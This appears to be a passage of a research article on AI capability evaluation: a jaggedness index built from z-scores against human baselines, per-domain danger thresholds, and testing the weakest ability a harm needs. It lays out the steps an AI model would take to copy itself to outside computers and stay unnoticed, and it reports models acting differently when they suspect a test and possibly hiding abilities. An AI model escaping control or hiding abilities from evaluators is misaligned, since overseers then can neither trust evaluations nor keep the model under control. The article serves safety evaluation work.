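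Their worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Human AIME competitors, who are already strong at mathematics, averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean (z = 1.99). On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human mean (z = −1.02).

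The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. With only two tasks, it is half the distance between them:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles. A model with a J of zero would have the same lead over people, or the same deficit, at everything, so a smooth model could be either useless or superhuman.

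J can be misleading by itself. A perfect score on both tests would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, so even a perfect model would look somewhat jagged. The limit of 3 also hides some progress, since a model whose z for hacking rose from 3 to 10 would have the same J. And J doesn't depend on which ability is strong, so a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at poetry could have the same J as a model with the reverse abilities.

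A change in J can also mean either more or less risk. A falling J might mean that a model has gained the common sense to avoid accidents, or the last ability it needed for a dangerous plan. The full profile is more useful because it shows which gap has closed.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. Morris and colleagues suggest that a profile could cover mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as programming, or the economic tasks people use AI for. Practical skills seem best for assessing danger, especially when models are compared with experts, because a hacker has to beat a professional security team. Evaluators should also test models with the tools they will have in use, since a search engine or another program can make up for a weakness the model has on its own.

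### Thresholds for each domain

AI companies already set separate thresholds for some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, building weapons and automating AI research. A model that crosses one threshold triggers extra safeguards, even if it is weak in other areas. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #181* that a wide release was still on track.

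A warning threshold has to be low enough to give developers time to act. In the five-ability model, an ability takes about 13 months to rise from 10% to 50% reliability. If progress were four times as fast, it would take just over three months, so a company that tested its models every six months could miss the warning. METR's May review raised a related problem with thresholds for AI research. Showing that a model can't fully automate research doesn't rule out the danger from a model that greatly speeds it up.

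Separate thresholds can also miss the risk from combined capabilities. Suppose a company treats a 50% chance of success as dangerous in each domain. A model with a 45% chance of getting into an organisation by hacking and a 45% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee falls below both thresholds. If the two chances are independent, a model that tries both methods has about a 70% chance of getting in.

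A capability threshold helps only if the safeguards it triggers work. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons (a program that screens for dangerous content).

### Testing the weakest needed ability

Evaluators can also start from a specific harm and list what a model would have to do to cause it. To copy itself to outside computers, for example, a model might have to find the files that contain it, get past security, obtain a server and keep running there unnoticed. If it succeeds at these steps 90%, 80%, 90% and 3% of the time, the whole plan works about 2% of the time, which seems fairly safe.

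If evaluators do the last step for the model, its success rate rises to 65%. This shows that safety depends almost entirely on the model's inability to stay unnoticed, so evaluators should often test whether it can do so, and developers should strengthen the other defences before the model gets better at this. A model that failed at all four steps would be much further from danger, though it might score almost the same on the whole plan.

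METR already tests several abilities separately. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) judged how the model might affect AI research using five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about concepts. It had 10 business days for this testing and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

Such tests are less reliable if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its hacking scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that the scenario was a test. Evaluators can't tell from these results alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They would face a similar problem with a model that deliberately hid an ability, because its failures would look like those of a model that lacked the ability.

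### Uses of a general index

A single index is still useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Morris and colleagues regard a rise in a model's general level as an early sign that dangerous capabilities may follow, because complex attacks combine reasoning, programming and knowledge of a field. Moonshot's experiment provides some support for this view.

An index can also help evaluators find unusual models. If a model's other scores predict 40% on a biology test and it scores 80%, evaluators should find out why, even if 80% is below the danger threshold. Without the index, they would have no expected score to compare it with.

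Finally, a company can use an index to decide how often to run more detailed tests. It could test every dangerous ability each time its best model gained three ECI points, instead of on fixed dates. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would mean a full round of tests about every 11 weeks. If that pace doubled, the tests would become twice as frequent. The company would have to measure its unreleased models as well, because it may use them for its own research months before anyone outside can test them.
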